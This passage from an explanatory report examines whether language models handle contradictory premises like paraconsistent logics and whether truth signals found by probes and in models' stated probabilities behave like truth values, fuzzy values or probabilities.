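| All dogs have a tail. David is a dog. David does not have a tail. | yes | no | 7% |
| All dogs have a tail. David and Chuck are dogs. Chuck does not have a tail. | yes | yes | 30% |

In the second row, "David has a tail" follows in classical logic in two ways, by applying the rule to David and by explosion. The models almost always rejected this conclusion.

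Disjunctive syllogism would be a better test than an unrelated conclusion, because it is reasonable to use in ordinary cases. A researcher could give a model the records about the pump and the valve, with and without the report that the fault is in the pump, and check whether the report stops the model from concluding that the fault is in the valve. None of the five studies made this comparison.

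The chain experiment provides the closest evidence on modus ponens from a contradictory premise. To get from X₀ to X₅, a model has to use X₂, which the premises also deny. The models trained for direct answers usually concluded X₅, which follows in classical logic and in LP with a stronger conditional. The reasoning models often answered "indeterminate", which fits both plain LP and minimally inconsistent LP. But plain LP also requires "indeterminate" for consistent chains, where the models nearly always answered "true". Of the logics in the first table, only minimally inconsistent LP fits the reasoning models' answers on both kinds of chain.

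It does not fit the results for conclusions unrelated to the conflict. Chuck's missing tail contradicts the strict rule, but this conflict does not involve David. Minimally inconsistent LP therefore keeps the conclusion about David, and so does classical logic. The models accepted it only 30% of the time, down from 75% without the premise about Chuck. Extra information alone doesn't explain the drop, because acceptance stayed between 65% and 68% when the added premise was irrelevant and caused no conflict. The contradiction made models infer too little, rather than too much, about conclusions unrelated to it.

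### Dropping, overlooking or reinterpreting a premise

The results about dogs have a simpler explanation. A model that learns of a dog without a tail may decide that "All dogs have a tail" is false and stop using it. It would then answer "yes" in the first row and "no" in the other two, which matches the direction of all three results. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also found that acceptance of conclusions like the one about David fell to 38% when a premise stated only that some other individual might be an exception to the strict rule, which supports this explanation. These results are averages over 28 older models, though, and the models could have been answering in several different ways.

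Dropping a premise restores consistency, and classical logic is then enough for the rest of the problem, so this approach is closer to repairing a database than to reasoning with a paraconsistent logic. DeepSeek-R1 openly set aside the quarter of a skein in its reasoning about the yarn. DeepSeek-V3 also dropped a premise when answering another problem from Li and colleagues, in which a school had both twice and three times as many boys as girls. It pointed out the contradiction and continued with the second figure, which it called "more specific".

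A model can also overlook a premise. The models that followed the chain to X₅ may never have compared X₂ with the statement that X₂ is false, or they may have reinterpreted a premise, for example by reading "If X₁ then X₂" as a rule with exceptions. In all these cases the model avoids inferring that 1 = 0 and so appears to tolerate the contradiction, but its inference is paraconsistent only if the premises it uses still include both A and "not A".

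Questions about the premises could help separate these possibilities. Suppose a model receives A, "not A" and "if A then B", and we ask which sentences follow. If it overlooked "not A", it should accept A and B but reject "not A". If it dropped A, it should accept "not A" but not A or B. A model using LP with a stronger conditional should accept A, "not A" and B, while one using minimally inconsistent LP should accept A and "not A" but not B. A classical reasoner should accept all three and any unrelated sentence. A model might still accept A and "not A" by copying them from the prompt, so the answers about B and the unrelated sentence matter most.

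## Whether truth signals inside language models behave like truth values

A model's answers often can't show how it handled a contradiction, so researchers have also looked for signals of truth in models' internal states and in the probabilities that models assign to statements. Some of these signals are intermediate or conflicting and resemble the extra truth values of fuzzy logic or LP, but they could also be probabilities or errors.

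### How a probe reads a truth signal

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from a model's internal states, the numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or part of a word). Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built truth probes in these steps:

1. Give the model about a thousand statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the numbers for the last token at one layer.
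2. Subtract the average over all the statements.
3. Choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum, s, tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Turn s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s is 0, the score is 0.5, and if s is 2, it is 0.88.
5. Check the scores on new statements.

The weights define a truth direction. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found such directions more simply, by subtracting averages, as Bae later did. They presented evidence that the directions carry over between topics and sentence structures.

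Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that the signal comes from the model, not the probe. Their probes reached 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after they replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

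The formula in step 4 produces a score between 0 and 1 whatever the signal means, so the score is not necessarily a degree of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) points out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't separate true from false statements of that kind.

The probability a model gives to the next word has a different problem, because it is shared among all possible words. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give the example of a small model that assigned "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first sentence is true, but its last word has a low probability because many other words would also make it true.

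### Whether the parts fix the value of the whole

In LP and fuzzy logic, the values of A and B determine the value of "A and B", but the probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B". Suppose someone has rolled a fair die, and a signal has the value 0.5 for each of the claims "The roll is even", "The roll is at least 4", "The roll is odd" and "The roll is not odd". The table shows what the signal should be for three combinations of these claims. The last column assumes that each claim has the value b (both true and false) instead of 0.5.

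| Combined claim | Probability | Weak fuzzy "and" | Strong fuzzy "and" | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and at least 4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | b |
| Even and odd | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | b |
| Even and not odd | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | b |

A signal that behaves like a truth value should be the same in all three rows, while one that behaves like a probability should vary because it depends on how the two claims are related.

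Negation can't distinguish fuzzy values from probabilities, because the values of A and "not A" must add up to 1 in both Łukasiewicz logic and probability theory. If a signal's values for A and "not A" don't add up to 1, the signal might be mistaken, or it might represent a glut (both true and false) when the sum is above 1 or a gap (neither) when it is below, as in First Degree Entailment.

### Negated and combined statements

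Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The result also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false negations above true ones. The probe may have detected, for example, that Paris and France belong together before the model had processed "not". In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Around layer 12, a direction that reverses with "not" was still about as strong as one that doesn't.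 Bao and colleagues read their 8B models at about that layer, so some of the failures they found may come from reading the models too early.

Probes trained on simple statements also did better than chance on "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, although "or" was harder on three of the six topics. But truth directions often fail when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. This makes the readings in *Phantom Paradoxes* weaker evidence, because they used a direction fitted to simple sums.

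None of this shows which logic the signal follows. When each part of a statement is plainly true or plainly false, classical logic, LP, fuzzy logic and probability theory all give the whole statement the same value. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A decisive test would combine statements with intermediate scores in different ways, as in the example of the die.

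### Probes with a class for "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes on 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each, to classify statements as "true", "false" or "neither". The statements were about cities, medicines and word meanings, and the "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained a separate probe for each class, then converted the three results into probabilities that add up to 1.

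Two-class probes that could abstain still often classified statements about invented things as confidently true or false, while the three-class probes did much better. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. A measure of how many dimensions they span was 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas exact opposites would give 1. The "neither" statements therefore do not seem to lie simply halfway between true and false, as a fuzzy value of 0.5 would.

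The meaning of "neither" is less clear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define it as too little support for either a statement or its negation. This resembles Belnap's value n, which applies when his computer has received no information about a claim. The liar sentence differs because more information would not settle it. All the "neither" statements contain invented names, so a probe could also succeed by detecting unfamiliar words, even on a topic outside its training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know. The probe also has no class for "both", and its probabilities add up to 1, so a statement can't score high on both truth and falsity.

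They also shifted the models' internal states along the "true" direction just before the end of a statement. This affected the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one, which is evidence that the direction influences what a model writes. They did not run this test on the "neither" direction.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compared three-class probes with a three-valued logic of conditionals. In this logic, "Given X, P" has the same value as P unless X is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. "Given X, P" should therefore never have a higher probability of being true than P. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements met this condition and three similar ones exactly. But meeting all four conditions typically required only small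 adjustments, at 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

The near-agreement is weak evidence that the models use this logic, because some of the agreement comes from training the probe for conditionals on labels that followed the same rule.

### Probabilities for a claim and its negation

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argued that a language model's probabilities for a claim and its negation would add up to less than 1, or the model would give different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found that the direction of the error depends on how one reads the probability.

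They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In some items, the labels were that a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning mode turned off. For Qwen, they used both the probability that its first word would be "yes" and the probability it stated when asked for one.

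| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Here "yes" means a probability above 0.5. Qwen seems to treat many claims as gaps when judged by the first word of its answers, but its stated probabilities look more like gluts. At least one of these impressions must come from the method used to read its answers.

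Stated confidence can also be far too high. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had another Qwen model answer each of 1,500 questions 16 times and rate its confidence in its answers. Its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average, when the total should be at most 1. When they instead measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer, the total was 1 by definition. But in 31% of two-step questions, the model was still more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone, which breaks another rule of probability. Matta and colleagues note that such a violation may come from the model's beliefs or from the method for measuring them.

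In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 about the 2020 US presidential election. The model handled negation almost perfectly. The sum of its probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for people. However, the six questions about single states came first and the model could see its last seven answers, so it could have subtracted one answer from 1 to get the other.

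The probabilities for the four combinations of winners in two states also added up to almost exactly 1. This counts against both fuzzy versions of "and". If each candidate had the value 0.5 in each state, weak "and" would make the four combinations add up to 2, and strong "and" would make them add up to 0. However, a rule that always multiplied the values would also give a total of 1, and the model may again have used its earlier answers. In 18.8% of its judgments about combinations, GPT-5 gave "A and B" a higher value than A or B, which neither probability theory nor either fuzzy rule allows.

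In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) prevented models from seeing their earlier answers. In one item, a model has to estimate whether a factory will close, given reports from several sources, including a newspaper that has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The factory has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. The chance that the newspaper is careful and the factory closes is 0.03. If the closure still had a 0.307 chance but were unrelated to whether the newspaper is careful, the chance of both would be 0.08. To get such items right, a model therefore has to use the relation between the claims as well as their separate values.

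When the prompt gave every number, all seven models solved such items almost exactly. Over all the items that tested this rule, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Some models did much worse on claims that had several parts and evidence given only in words. The average gap on those claims was equivalent, for a probability near 50%, to about 15 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

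So the best models' stated numbers behave much more like probabilities than fuzzy truth values. But the prompts asked for probabilities and the models could calculate before answering, so this doesn't show that their internal truth signals follow the rules of probability.

### A third value, uncertainty or a different context

The separate direction for "neither" is the best evidence that models represent a third truth value, but that value probably concerns missing information. Sums above and below 1 are poor evidence for gluts and gaps, because Qwen's errors changed direction with the method used to read the values. Similarly, Allen and colleagues' models verified and refuted the same claim far more often when the wording of the requests encouraged it.

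Uncertainty explains intermediate values better than it explains conflicting ones. A coherent reasoner that knows nothing about a claim can give 0.5 to both the claim and its negation, and the two values still sum to 1. But uncertainty may make mistakes more likely. Jev's average error was 0.142 where it was least confident and 0.018 where it was most confident. Qwen's first-word error hardly changed, from 0.296 to 0.272.

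Many conflicts seem to come from differences between contexts:

- When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original one.
- Dies and colleagues put other claims that a model did not reject before a claim it accepted. Support for the accepted claim stayed above their threshold in about 88% of cases for cities, 71% for medicines and 74% for word meanings.
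- Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence in forecasts by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. Irrelevant details could increase it about tenfold.

Differences in wording do not explain every conflict. Potash asked some questions in three ways and found that GLM 5.3's errors mostly averaged out, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's persisted. An error that persists across wordings could still be a mistake in reasoning, so persistence alone does not establish a third truth value.

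New information could help distinguish uncertainty from a third truth value like the one proposed for the liar sentence. If a model is given the supposed location of an invented city, an uncertain signal about its location should move toward true or false, but no fact about the world would move the signal for the liar sentence in this way.

### Why values do not reveal the rule of inference

Even a perfect probe would show only the values of sentences, and different logics can use the same values. LP and Kleene's logic share their truth tables, but only LP allows a sentence with the middle value to be asserted, so disjunctive syllogism is valid in Kleene's logic but not in LP. If a probe found the middle value for "The fault is in the pump" and false for "The fault is in the valve", its readings would fit either logic.

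A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Changing the model's internal states can show that a signal affects the next words, but not which rule the model uses to get from premises to a conclusion. To study the rule, a researcher could give a model the two records about the pump and the valve, then change the signal for "The fault is in the pump" from false to both true and false. If the model follows LP, it should stop concluding that the fault is in the valve. This experiment needs a direction for "both", which none of these probes provides.
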